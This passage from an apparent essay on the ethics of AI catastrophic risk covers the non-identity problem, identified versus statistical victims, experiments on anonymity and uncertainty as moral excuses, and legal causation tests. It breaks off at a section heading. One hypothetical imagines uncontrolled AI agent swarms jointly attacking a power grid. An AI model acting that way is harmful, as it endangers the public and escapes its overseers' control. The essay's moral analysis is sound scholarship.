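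Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution to the non-identity problem, but a developer can't make much use of it to deny injury. It doesn't apply to people who are alive when AI systems take over, since they lose power they would otherwise have kept. It also doesn't apply if life in 2200 isn't worth living. And most philosophers who discuss resource depletion treat its apparent harmlessness as a puzzle to solve rather than a reason to permit it.

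### Statistical lives

Many people who would die in an AI catastrophe are already alive, so their existence doesn't depend on what a company does now. It is unclear whether hurting someone is less bad when nobody knows who it will be.

In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted identified people with statistical victims, who can be expected to die but whom nobody can pick out beforehand. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki, 2018) quotes his example of a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas. Strangers swamp the post office with coins to save her. But if people read that Massachusetts hospitals will get worse without a sales tax, causing slightly more preventable deaths, few will shed a tear or reach for their checkbooks.

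The same preference seems to affect which harms people are willing to cause. Żuradzki cites the economist John Broome, who noted in 1978 that people object much more strongly to a big construction project if it endangers someone they can identify than if it is nearly certain to kill someone they can't.

*Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) collects arguments about whether this preference is justified. The question matters in medicine, where some ethicists argued that a limited AIDS budget in Africa should go to prevention, because prevention would save more people, whose lives are just as real as those of patients. Others thought it would be unfair to abandon people who were already sick.

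Norman Daniels, one of the collection's editors, thought that the concentration of risk on one person might be a reason to favor that person. Żuradzki illustrates this with five women. Without help, Alice will certainly die, and so will one of her four friends, though nobody knows which. You can save either Alice or whichever friend would have died, so one woman dies either way. Daniels saw a reason to save Alice, because she faces certain death while each friend has a 75% chance of surviving without your help. He suggested that this reason might be weak enough to matter only in breaking ties.

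Hare objects that living is what matters, not having had a good chance of living. If the friend dies, her earlier 75% chance is little consolation. Bowen made a similar objection to treating risk as a harm.

Stefánsson, who defended the view that risk is a harm, also thinks that chances of survival matter in themselves, and that an increase matters more for a person whose chance is low. *Future-oriented chance prioritarianism* (Żuradzki 2026) makes this idea precise by setting the value of a chance equal to its square root. Raising one person's chance of survival from 40% to 50% is then worth about 0.075, while raising another's from 80% to 90% is worth about 0.054.

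Żuradzki also shows that such a rule can give conflicting answers because it doesn't determine whose chances to compare. In one example, a pandemic vaccine could protect either a million people aged 55 to 64, of whom 2,505 would otherwise die, or a million aged 65 to 74, of whom 2,500 would. The younger group is more likely to catch the virus, but the older group is more likely to die if infected. The younger group should get the vaccine if we apply the square roots to everyone in each group, but the older group should if we apply them only to the people who will be infected.

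Ex ante contractualism, which judges a risk by each person's prospects beforehand, also tends to favor identified people. Żuradzki objects to it with the case of a vaccine that will kill only children with a rare gene. If doctors know who carries the gene, those children have an overwhelming complaint against using the vaccine. If nobody has tested them, each child has only a small chance of being a carrier, and so a weaker complaint. Frick, who defends the view, says that doctors should find out when a test is simple and costs nothing. But his view still makes the strength of a complaint depend on the price of a test, and it could reward decision-makers for not finding out. An AI company could weaken people's complaints in the same way by not studying which groups its model endangers.

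Otsuka (2015), in *Risking Life and Limb*, a chapter of the collection, avoids this by arguing that we should discount a complaint by the chance that somebody will suffer the harm, instead of by each individual's chance. If it is certain that one of Alice's four friends will die, the complaint on behalf of that friend is as strong as Alice's, even though none of the four knows that she is the one. Otsuka's approach seems right to me as a guide for public decisions, since the death will be just as bad for the person who dies.

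In some cases there may be no fact about who the victim is. *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (Hare 2012) asks whether people who don't give to charity can console themselves that nobody is worse off as a result. Suppose a donation would have bought mosquito nets, but it was never made. Which village got the nets, and which child there escaped malaria, would have depended on many details that were never settled. There may be no particular child of whom it is true that she would have lived. Żuradzki reserves the word "statistical" for such victims and distinguishes them from people whose identity is settled but unknown, like the untested carriers of the gene.

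Otsuka thinks that even this hardly weakens the case for preventing the greater harm, and the example of vaccination supports his view. If a campaign cuts deaths from a disease by 1,000, there may be no fact about which 1,000 people it saved, but a health minister who canceled it would still be responsible for 1,000 more deaths.

Philosophers who favor identified people disagree about how much extra weight those people deserve. Some would use it only to break ties, while others would let it outweigh a larger number of deaths. This dispute is about priority, and it doesn't support a developer who treats unidentified victims as if they didn't count.

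### Everyone alive

Extinction is an exception to most of this because its victims are easy to identify. If AI kills everyone, the victims are you, your neighbors and everybody else on Earth at the time.

Most of the people who would die if AI caused human extinction in ten years are already alive. The world had about 8.3 billion people in July 2026 and will have just over 9 billion by 2037, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population*, which draws on United Nations figures. The populations and birth rates in *All countries*, a table from France's national demographic institute (INED), imply about 128 million births a year in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America. North America and Oceania add perhaps 5 million a year, which brings the total to about 1.3 billion births over ten years. After allowing for children who would die of other causes, roughly 14% of the people alive in 2036 will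 have been born since 2026, and the other 86% are alive now. If extinction came after five years, about 93% of the victims would be people who are alive now.

The remaining victims would be children under ten. Some of them might exist only because a company released its model, since a release that changed many people's lives would also change when they had children. A girl born in 2030 and killed in 2036 may have had six happy years that she wouldn't otherwise have had, so the non-identity problem could apply to the release, but it wouldn't apply to what the company did after she was born. If the company could have shut the model down in 2033 and chose not to, she lost the rest of her life because of that choice.

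Other catastrophes have less definite victims. The table compares three, each with an invented 10% chance of happening:

| Catastrophe | Victims already born | Average living person's chance of dying in it | Chance that somebody dies in it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person in 1,000 dies, a year from now | About 98% | 0.01% | 10% |
| Extinction, ten years from now | About 86% | About 9% | 10% |
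| Extinction, a century from now | Almost none | Almost zero | 10% |

The word "abstract" suits the first of these better than extinction within a decade. About 8.3 million people would die, nearly all of them alive today, and nobody could say which ones. The case resembles Rüger's opaque glass boxes, but with the whole world's population. Each person's risk would be one in 10,000, the yearly limit that Britain's HSE sets for members of the public. Someone who looked only at individual risks might therefore find a 10% chance of 8.3 million deaths tolerable. On Otsuka's approach, the complaint is weighted by the full 10%, which is a thousand times each person's risk.

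For extinction in ten years, the two ways of discounting give almost the same answer, because everyone would die together. Nobody knows whether this will happen, but that is a doubt about the injury, not about who the victims would be. A developer therefore can't dismiss near-term extinction on the grounds that the victims are unknown, and has to argue that it is unlikely.

If AI caused human extinction a century from now, almost all of the victims would be people who are not yet born, and whom developers today can't name. Most would owe their existence to choices people make before then, including choices about AI. If a company's release led both to their births and, decades later, to their deaths, the non-identity problem would apply in full, giving the company its strongest case that it had wronged nobody. The people running AI systems a century from now couldn't use that defense, because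 they would be killing their own contemporaries.

A complete list of eight billion names may still feel abstract, of course. Knowing who the victims are doesn't guarantee that anyone pictures them.

### When the developer is also a victim

Developers would die in an extinction too, but that doesn't seem to make their gamble more acceptable. Philosophers appear to have written little about whether sharing a risk excuses imposing it, though ordinary cases suggest that it doesn't. Beth could have killed herself as well as Adam on her way home, and nobody thinks better of her for it. A mountaineer may climb a dangerous face, but she may not rope sleeping strangers to herself first, because she can consent to the danger only for herself.

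Sharing a risk is some evidence of good faith. Passengers have a reason to trust a pilot who is on the plane with them, because he presumably wants to land safely. That reassurance is weaker when people want different things. In the earlier comparison with surgery, the gamble was good for an 80-year-old but bad for a 20-year-old. If the 80-year-old ran the company, she would fully share the risk but still be gambling with the 20-year-old's life on terms he had good reason to refuse.

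A founder's fear for her own life also gives other people only limited protection. Suppose she would accept a 10% chance of dying in return for a fortune and a place in history. If she thinks only of herself, she will take the same gamble whether it endangers only her or all 8.3 billion people, because she can lose only her own life either way. In the second case, nearly all of the risk falls on other people, even though she gets most of the reward.

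A murderer wrongs the victim even though the victim can't complain, so having nobody left to complain after an extinction wouldn't mean that nobody was wronged. People can also complain beforehand, as Jacob Coxon did.

The absence of complaints would matter more if everyone had agreed to the gamble. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard consider a more extreme case, in which humanity unanimously decides to cause its own extinction. On some plausible views this would wrong nobody, but Kaczmarek and Beard disagree because earlier generations gave up lives and livelihoods for the good of posterity, and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. They later explained that people who make a sacrifice for others entrust the beneficiaries with a duty to get as much value from it as possible.

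The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns doubts that obligations can follow from how worthwhile a sacrifice was. Her doubt is reasonable, since a son doesn't seem to wrong his parents by dropping out of the college they saved for, even if they are very disappointed. Humanity hasn't agreed to risk extinction from AI, so imposing that risk would wrong many living people, whether or not it also wrongs the dead.

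### People who would never be born

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Many people who worry about extinction consider this the greatest loss, but it is hard to say who would suffer it, because people who never exist have no lives that could go worse.

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, cause living people pain or death, and traumatize them psychologically. As a contractualist, she accepts only the last two. Frick also denies that preventing future lives is part of what makes causing extinction wrong.

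Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reject the assumption behind both arguments. Drawing on Parfit's late work, they argue that merely possible people could have a claim to exist. One objection is that a couple who decide not to have children would then wrong the children they might have had. Beard and Kaczmarek could reply that the couple's own claims are stronger, but it would still be strange to think that the couple owed anyone a justification.

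If an AI killed everyone within ten years, the dispute would affect only how terrible the act was, since Finneron-Burns also counts eight billion deaths as a wrong. The dispute matters much more for a less violent catastrophe, such as an AI-designed virus that made everyone on Earth sterile but caused no other symptoms. Finneron-Burns could object to the grief of people who wanted children and to the fear and hardship of growing old in an emptying world. Beard and Kaczmarek could also object on behalf of the children who would never be born.

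## Whether unidentified and uncertain victims make harm easier to commit

Sykes and Matza suspected that conscience restrains offenders less when they aren't aware of a victim. If they were right, people should take risks with unidentified strangers that they would refuse to take with someone they could identify. Psychologists have tested versions of this prediction for more than twenty years, though apparently never on AI developers.

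Most of the experiments are about helping. People who keep their money instead of giving it to charity usually break no rule, so they have little to neutralize. Experiments in which people cheat or mislead somebody are closer to what the theory describes, but there are fewer of them.

### Giving money to a particular person

When strangers send money to save a sick girl, they may be responding to her age or her photograph, and not to her being a particular person. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, removed such details. In their first experiment, 76 students each got $10 in paper tokens, and half were to lose theirs by drawing a card. Students who kept their money could share it with one who lost theirs, whom they knew only as a number. Those who drew the number before deciding how much to give gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it just afterwards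 gave $2.12. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large for such a small change in procedure.

Small and Loewenstein then asked 234 people in Pittsburgh to donate some of the $5 they had just earned to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. The letter described four needy families. It said either that the charity had already chosen one of them or that it would choose one, but never identified the family. People gave $2.93 on average if the charity had already chosen and $2.33 if it hadn't. This difference was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and it barely reached statistical significance.

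In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) used a stronger contrast. They invited 121 people at a university to give some of their $5 to Save the Children. Those who saw a picture and short description of a little girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. Other participants first read a short lesson saying that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The lesson narrowed the gap by reducing donations for the girl to $1.36, while donations for the statistical victims stayed low, at $1.26.

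The finding has not held up. Maier and colleagues repeated the study in 2024 and found no sign that people give more to an identified victim, according to *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. Given their margin of error, identification could explain at most about 0.3% of the variation in donations. If the original finding had held up and also applied to AI, telling developers that they neglect statistical victims might not make them care more about those victims.

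The psychologist Feldman, who worked on that replication, summarized the wider evidence in a signed peer review of another team's project. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. In the largest of those studies, with 12,802 participants, the correlation was 0.004. The average was probably too high, because experiments that find an effect are easier to publish. Maier and colleagues corrected for this and found a correlation of about 0.002.

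Feldman's group also ran a larger test of a related idea, that people give most to a single identified victim. They recruited 2,003 Americans online, kept 1,835 after exclusions, and asked how much of an imaginary $5 each would give to save either one sick child or eight. Some participants saw the children's names, ages and photographs, while others didn't. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details made a clear difference. People offered somewhat less when the researchers described the children as Russian. The test was limited because nobody gave real money and many people offered the full $5, which left them no room to give more.

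Feldman acknowledges that he has a stake in this dispute and says he came to the subject hoping to find a solid effect. His table of recent studies also includes several by other researchers that found weak effects or none. On current evidence, naming a victim makes hardly any difference to how much people give on average.

That is surprising, because counterexamples come easily to mind. Strangers sent more than $700,000 when a small girl known as Baby Jessica fell into a well in Texas in 1987. But a few famous rescues are weak evidence about the typical case, because people don't remember the many identified children who attracted no donations. Baby Jessica also had days of television coverage, which victims don't get just by being identified.

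The result for one child and eight may be more relevant to AI than the result for names. If people offer about the same to save eight lives as to save one, they probably won't worry a thousand times as much about eight billion deaths as about eight million. An engineer who isn't moved by the scale of a possible catastrophe may be reacting to large numbers as most people do, rather than making an excuse.

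### Misleading people without names

A finding of no effect on donations doesn't show whether people treat unnamed victims worse. Donors can ignore a request without feeling guilty, but most people feel at least a little guilty when they cheat somebody, and they might feel less guilty if the victim is unnamed.

*The Effects of Victim Anonymity on Unethical Behavior* (Yam and Reynolds, 2016) reports three experiments on this question. Participants withheld more life-saving products from anonymous victims than from identifiable ones, divided a payment more unfairly with an anonymous partner, and cheated an anonymous person more. In all three experiments, differences in how guilty participants expected to feel statistically accounted for the differences in their behavior.

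The guilt result fits Sykes and Matza's account of the unseen victim well, because it concerns a feeling people expect before they act and doesn't require them to justify anything to themselves. But a statistical link between expected guilt and behavior doesn't prove that the expectation affected the behavior. People who had already decided to cheat might have predicted that they wouldn't feel bad about it. To test this, an experimenter would have to change how much guilt people expect and see whether their cheating changes. Withholding a product is closer to refusing help than to causing harm, so the experiment on cheating bears most directly on the theory.

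In *More Affected = More Neglected*, Sah and Loewenstein (2011) studied advisers who had a financial reason to mislead. An adviser saw a grid of 900 dots, 455 of them filled in, and advised another participant on how many were filled in. The other participant saw only nine of the dots and would win a $5 voucher for guessing within ten of the correct number. Advisers with a conflict of interest got $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high, so they could earn more by giving advice that made the other participant miss the prize.

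The first experiment involved 171 people from Pittsburgh. Advisers with a conflict of interest recommended 573 on average when they didn't know whom they were advising, and 523 when they knew the person's first name and age. The second figure is about 0.4 standard deviations lower but still far too high. Advisers without a conflict recommended between 470 and 485 whether or not they had a name. But the effect of a name was not significantly larger for advisers with a conflict than for those without one, so this experiment is weak evidence that names reduce the influence of a conflict.

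In the second experiment, all 160 advisers had a conflict, and some advised five people instead of one. Afterwards, Sah and Loewenstein offered each adviser a $2 bonus for an accurate estimate that nobody else would use. The correct number was again 455:

| Who received the advice | Average advice | Adviser's own later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person, named | 496 | 451 |
| One person, unnamed | 573 | 492 |
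| Five people, named | 592 | 516 |
| Five people, unnamed | 588 | 501 |

When there was one recipient, naming them reduced the exaggeration from 118 dots to 41, a difference of about half a standard deviation. With five recipients, naming them made no difference. If that pattern is real, a complete list of the victims of an AI catastrophe wouldn't make developers much more careful, because it would contain eight billion names.

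The right-hand column matters most for neutralization theory because it suggests that some advisers came to believe part of their own exaggeration. Those who had misled an unnamed person or a group still overestimated the number of dots when they had a reason to be accurate. Advisers with one named recipient gave the best advice but rated it the worst. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that the bias toward unnamed people may be partly unconscious, but they also allow that advisers might have repeated an inflated number to look consistent. A developer who has told investors for years that catastrophe is far-fetched could come to believe it in the same way, and would then sincerely deny making excuses.

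These results need replication before anyone relies on them. The combined effect of naming and being alone was only just significant in the second experiment, and it was not significant when Sah and Loewenstein didn't adjust for the advisers' race. Loewenstein was also an author of both donation studies above, one of which later failed to replicate. That doesn't suggest anything improper, but small experiments from the same period with borderline results have often turned out to be wrong.

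*Nameless + harmless = blameless* (Gino, Shu and Bazerman, 2010), a well-known paper on judging harm, should carry no weight at present. It reported five studies in which people thought an act less unethical if its victims were unidentifiable or if it happened to cause no harm. Gino helped collect the data for all five, according to *Nameless Plus Harmless = Blameless*, a page on the Many Co-Authors website, where her co-authors disclose who handled the data. Bazerman states there that he never had access to the raw data. Harvard investigators concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies the misconduct. The investigators' findings didn't cover the 2010 paper, but Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a failed replication of one of its studies and no longer stands by its claims.

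### Risk as a reason to keep the money

Calling AI catastrophe "speculative" draws attention to doubt about whether anyone will be hurt, which is a separate question from whether the victims can be identified. The best experiment on doubt as an excuse is again about charity. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (Exley, 2016), 100 Stanford students chose repeatedly between payments to themselves and to the American Red Cross. Some payments were certain, while others carried a risk of paying nothing.

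Exley first worked out how large a donation each student valued as much as $10 in cash. She then added a 5% chance that the donation would come to nothing. Students valued the risky donation 8% less when they compared it with a smaller but certain donation, about as one would expect. But they valued it 32% less, at about $6.80, when they compared it with cash for themselves.

Students treated risks to their own money in the opposite way. A 50% chance that a payment to themselves would fail lowered its value to them by about 50% when no donation was at stake, but by only about 40% when the alternative was to give money to the Red Cross. They became more or less cautious about risk depending on which let them keep the money.

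It is hard to show that an executive applies a similar double standard to AI's dangers and benefits, because the evidence for the two is never quite the same. In Exley's experiment, each student faced the same odds in both conditions, so an honest dislike of uncertainty can't explain the difference. She found a similar pattern when the money would go to another participant instead of a charity. People also seem to use unknown odds as an excuse about as readily as known ones, which matters for AI because nobody has reliable odds.

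The students were still only deciding whether to be generous. Exley showed that people can use risk as an excuse for not giving, but concluding that they would also use it to excuse endangering somebody goes beyond that finding.

### Whether harm follows and how bad it is

Kappes, Nussberger and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty about the impact of social decisions increases prosocial behaviour*, found that some kinds of uncertainty make people more careful. They distinguished uncertainty about whether a choice will hurt someone from uncertainty about how badly it will. For example, a sick employee who goes to work may not know whether she will infect a colleague, or whether an infected colleague would have a mild cough or end up in hospital.

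In their first study, 833 people online chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. They could take $1 and leave the stranger 10 cents, or take 85 cents and leave the stranger 85. In another version of the game, a virtual coin toss determined whether taking the dollar would hurt the stranger or leave them with 85 cents anyway. Participants could find out the result for free before choosing. This uncertainty made them much more selfish, by about 0.8 standard deviations.

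That figure partly reflects how Kappes and colleagues counted. In the uncertain version, they counted a choice as generous only if the person looked at the result of the coin toss and then chose the option that was better for the stranger. They counted people who didn't look, for whatever reason, as selfish. So the experiment mostly shows that many people leave free information unread when it might oblige them to give something up. An AI company does something similar when it calls the danger unknown and makes no effort to test for it. But some participants might have skipped the extra click out of haste or laziness, and a company that neglects safety tests for years can't use that explanation.

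Kappes and colleagues created the other kind of uncertainty by telling people that the stranger might be poor and depend on the money for food, be well off and spend it on entertainment, or be somewhere in between. These people were about as generous as people who knew that the stranger was poor, and more generous than people who knew nothing about the stranger's income. They did not use the doubt as an excuse to assume the stranger was rich. The result held in a second study with 1,320 participants. Uncertainty about something irrelevant, such as whether the stranger was an extrovert, had no such effect.

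A survey about a made-up illness gave a similar result. Participants imagined they had "African Flu" but felt well enough to finish an important project at the office. They were more likely to say they would stay home if they had read that their colleagues might include healthy people, who would barely notice the illness, and vulnerable people, who could suffer severely.

For *A dual-process approach to prosocial behavior under COVID-19 uncertainty* (2022), Costa, Fernandes and colleagues tested a version of this scenario in 2020 with a real disease. Mentioning vulnerable colleagues made no difference among the 496 participants, nearly all of them Portuguese. This may be weak evidence about the original finding, because people already knew in 2020 that COVID-19 was mild for some and deadly for others, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison group was itself facing uncertainty.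 But the result suggests that reminding people of a danger works best when they haven't heard about it before, and most AI developers have heard a great deal about catastrophe.

Catastrophic AI risk mostly involves the kind of doubt that made people selfish. Nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, but there is no doubt how bad that would be. Kappes and colleagues' more reassuring result applies better to smaller dangers. A company might expect criminals to misuse its model without knowing whether they will attack an online shop or a hospital, and that doubt could make the company more cautious if somebody brings it up.

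Even then, the chance of the worse outcome may have to be fairly high. Participants became more generous when the stranger had a one-in-three or 50% chance of being poor. When the chance was 10%, their choices didn't differ significantly from those of people who had heard only that some participants were poor. This doesn't show that people ignore a 10% chance of catastrophe, since the worst anyone could do in this game was cost a poor stranger 75 cents. Kappes and colleagues speculate that people would be more careful about a small chance of physical harm, such as endangering a pregnant woman with an infection.

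### Judging extinction

People who would never be born are the most absent victims. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked how much the public considers them. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The main question, which the researchers took from Derek Parfit, was whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead is worse than the step from 80% dead to everyone dead.

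Only about a quarter thought the last step was worse. Someone who counts only the people alive today would agree with the majority, because in a population of 8.3 billion, the first 80% is about 6.6 billion deaths and the last 20% is about 1.7 billion. The last step is worse only if the loss of later generations, or of everything humanity might go on to do, matters a great deal.

More people thought extinction was uniquely bad when the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, when the victims were an animal species, or when the question reminded them of long-term consequences. About three quarters thought so when any survivors would have gone on to build a utopia. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and think less about the future.

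That could be called the mildest form of denial of the victim, although philosophers such as Finneron-Burns hold that preventing births is not part of what makes extinction wrong. Nearly all respondents ranked extinction as the worst outcome, so their answers don't show that people would tolerate it.

### Whether the excuse comes before the act

Sykes and Matza thought that neutralizations come before an offense and make it possible. Exley's experiment supports a version of this, since the students already knew the risk when they chose, and their choices changed with it. Criminologists have more trouble establishing the order because they usually meet offenders after the crime. A burglar who says that the insurance company will pay might have thought so before the burglary or come up with it afterward.

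In *What Have We Learned from Five Decades of Neutralization Research?* (2005), the criminologists Maruna and Copes argued that neutralization theory has had mixed support partly because researchers used it to explain why people start offending. They asked how anyone can neutralize something they haven't yet done. They considered neutralizations more useful for explaining why people continue or stop.

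People can excuse an act they are still planning, just as a dieter can justify a dessert before ordering it. Excuses made afterwards also matter, because someone who has stolen once and decided that nobody was hurt will find the next theft easier, whatever he thought before the first.

Following people over time gives better evidence about whether the justification comes before the act. In *The Techniques of Neutralization and Violence* (1994), the criminologist Robert Agnew used a survey that interviewed the same American teenagers repeatedly. Few of them approved of violence in general, but many accepted justifications for it in particular situations. Accepting those justifications predicted later violence, especially among teenagers who disapproved of violence in general. This fits neutralization theory, which applies only to people who accept the norm they break.

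Agnew's evidence can't rule out that something else, such as a violent neighborhood, led teenagers first to accept the justifications and then to fight. A boy who says it is all right to hit someone who insults him may also be stating a moral rule he believes rather than making an excuse.

Later research on moral disengagement, the related theory that Nichol and colleagues used to interpret their interviews with medical AI developers, has similar limits. In 2014, Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel combined 27 samples with 17,776 children and teenagers and found a correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression. This is far stronger than anything in the research on naming victims. But a correlation between attitudes and behavior measured at about the same time would look the same whether excuses caused the aggression or followed it. Some evidence also suggests that people judge a victim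 more harshly after cheating them, so excuses probably both encourage harm and follow from it.

Whether an excuse comes before or after the act may matter less for AI companies than for a first-time burglar. A company that releases several models a year makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. If its managers respond to a safe release by telling themselves that the warnings were exaggerated, that excuse comes after one release and before the next.

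Researchers could still test whether doubts about catastrophe tend to follow a decision to work on AI. They could ask engineers with job offers from leading AI companies how likely they think a catastrophe is, and ask again a year later. If only those who took the jobs lowered their estimates, the job would be a likely cause, but not a certain one, because employees also learn things about the technology that outsiders don't know. Some employees might even become more worried once they see their company's models, as Jacob Coxon seems to have done at Anthropic.

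### From a $10 voucher to an AI company

The advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments could earn at most a $10 voucher for misleading someone, and the victim lost a chance at $5. An early employee of a successful AI company might own shares worth millions, and the possible harm includes human extinction. Nobody knows how the effects of anonymity and doubt change when the stakes are this much larger. Larger rewards give people a stronger motive to find an excuse, but worse harms should make a weak excuse harder to accept. Many people who would take an extra 15 cents at a stranger's expense would not risk the stranger's life for a fortune.

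Participants in experiments also decide alone, in private, within a few minutes, whereas an AI company may spend months on a release and involve safety researchers, lawyers and sometimes outside evaluators. Some of these people are there to question excuses. An engineer who had to explain to an outside evaluator such as METR why a danger was negligible would need a better reason than a student deciding whether to keep $5. But groups can also strengthen an excuse, because it sounds more reasonable when every colleague repeats it. NASA launched Challenger despite having many engineers and formal reviews. Experiments on people deciding alone can't show which effect is stronger in a company.

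Another difference is that nobody in these experiments put themselves in danger. Advisers with a conflict of interest had nothing to lose by exaggerating, whereas AI developers and their families would die in a human extinction. A developer can picture a victim by thinking of her own children, so it seems unlikely that she could go ahead mainly because the victims are unidentified. Doubt about whether the catastrophe will happen is a more plausible excuse, since it covers her children as well as strangers.

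## Harm that cannot be traced to one developer

Once a catastrophe has happened, nobody can call the harm speculative, but an AI company could still deny causing it. Sometimes this is only a denial of responsibility. It becomes a denial of injury when the company argues that nobody is worse off because of its own work. If ten companies all argue this, and each of them is right, it can look as if nobody was injured, even if millions of people died.

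Attribution means tracing a harm to the particular agent or act that caused it. It can fail for three reasons:

- Several causes were each enough to produce the harm, so removing any one would have changed nothing. This is called overdetermination.
- Many people each contributed an amount too small to notice.
- Somebody's act made the difference, but nobody can reconstruct whose.

A German court relied on versions of all three in a 2016 ruling, though a higher court later disagreed. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, had sued the power company RWE because its carbon emissions were helping to melt the glaciers above his town, which could cause a flood. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court in Essen ruled that the danger would remain even without RWE's emissions, that one company's share was too small to matter much, and that the emissions had mixed with everyone else's and could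 not be traced.

### The but-for test

Courts usually decide whether a defendant caused a harm by asking whether it would have happened "but for" what the defendant did. If Beth had hit Adam on her drunken drive home, she would have caused his injury, because it would not have happened but for her decision to drive.

The but-for test fails when two careless campers each start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a cabin that either would have destroyed by itself. The cabin would still have burned if only one camper had started a fire, so by this test neither camper caused it to burn down.

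*Causation in the law* (Moore, 2001) describes two alternative tests. Under the first, an act is a cause if it was a substantial factor in the harm. Under the second, which the legal scholar Richard Wright defended in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions (NESS). The first fire, together with dry wood and the absence of a fire engine, was enough to destroy the cabin, and those other conditions would not have destroyed it without the fire. The same is true of the second fire, so under this test both campers caused the loss.

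The NESS test also works when no single contribution is enough. Suppose seven AI companies each lose control of a swarm of agents, and all seven attack a power grid that any five swarms could bring down. Every company can truthfully say that the grid would have failed even without its agents. But any company's swarm and four others are enough to bring down the grid, while those four alone are not, so each company is a cause of the blackout under the test.

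AI developers more often appeal to a rival that hasn't acted yet, saying that someone else would build the technology if they didn't. Suppose a company's model causes a catastrophe, and a competitor would have released an equally dangerous model a month later. The competitor's model hadn't been released, so it can't be one of the conditions that produced the harm, and the first company still caused the catastrophe. The first company's release also made some difference, because without it everyone would have had at least another month to live, and perhaps time to prevent the second release.

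### A thousand switches

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses tiny contributions in the chapter *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*. The best-known case involves a thousand torturers. At first, each torturer had one victim and turned the switch on that victim's instrument a thousand times. No single turn made a difference the victim could notice, but by the end the pain was severe. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand instruments. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

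Each of these "harmless torturers" can say that he made no difference, or at least none that anyone felt, but a thousand people are still in agony. His claim is only about his own contribution. To settle whether anyone was injured, we can look at the victims.

We can also add up the pain each torturer caused. If a thousand turns produce one unit of agony in a victim, each torturer added a thousandth of a unit to each of a thousand victims. That comes to one unit, as much as he caused when he had a victim to himself.

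This sum assumes, as Parfit thought, that a pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with him that we shouldn't ignore acts with imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but considers his main arguments for that conclusion, including this one, highly questionable. But anyone who says that each turn of the switch adds nothing because the pain feels no worse has to explain how a thousand turns take the victims from comfort to agony.

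*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses another of Parfit's arguments, that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. This argument doesn't depend on imperceptible pain, and it also covers the two campers, whose separate contributions made no difference at all.

The argument about the torturers is harder to apply to people who don't know what the others are doing. The torturers know that a thousand buttons will produce agony, but a researcher who publishes a way to train models more cheaply may have no idea who will use it. In *The limits of liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) considers a developer whose published details help lagging companies catch up, which makes the leaders hurry and take less care. He thinks it would be neither feasible nor appropriate to make the first developer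 pay for the resulting harm. That seems right as a rule for courts, though the developer could still reasonably ask before publishing whether doing so would help start a race.

The leading AI companies have a weaker claim to be harmless torturers than an individual researcher or a supplier of cooling fans does, because only a handful of companies train the most powerful models. If five torturers each turned the switches two hundred times, their victims would notice when one of them stopped.

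### The 140 patients

Sometimes nobody can find out who caused a particular injury, even though the total harm is clear. Suppose 100 people in a district would normally get a certain cancer over 20 years. A factory contaminates the water and causes 40 more cases, so there are 140 patients. Nothing in a tumor shows whether the factory caused it. Each patient's chance of being one of the 40 is 40/140, or about 29%.

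A plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. The chance that the factory caused any one patient's cancer is only 29%, so all 140 patients would lose, although the factory gave 40 of them cancer. The factory's lawyer could accurately tell each patient, "We probably didn't hurt you." But it would be false to conclude from these reasonable denials of injury that the factory hurt nobody.

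The rule can also make a company pay too much. The table assumes that each cancer costs the patient $1 million, that everyone sues, and that 100 people would have become ill anyway:

| Cancers the factory caused | All patients | Each patient's chance that the factory was the cause | Damages if cause must be more likely than not | Harm the factory did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 140 | 29% | $0 | $40 million |
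| 100 | 200 | 50% | $0 | $100 million |
| 101 | 201 | 50.2% | $201 million | $101 million |
| 300 | 400 | 75% | $400 million | $300 million |

One extra cancer raises the amount a company owes from nothing to $201 million. A company that expects to stay below the liability threshold has no financial reason to take care, and one just above it pays for about twice the harm it caused.

The percentages are correct only if the factory's sole effect was to add cases. If it also made some of the other 100 patients ill years earlier than they would have been, it hurt more than 40 people, and 29% is too low.

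Suppose criminals break into 100 hospitals' computers in a typical year, and 140 in the year after a new AI model is released. If the model caused the extra 40 break-ins but investigators can't tell which attackers used it, there is only about a 29% chance that it caused the break-in at any particular hospital. The real situation would probably be worse for the hospitals, because attackers' methods and hospitals' defenses change every year, so nobody could be sure that there would have been only 100 break-ins without the model.

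### Dividing the bill by market share

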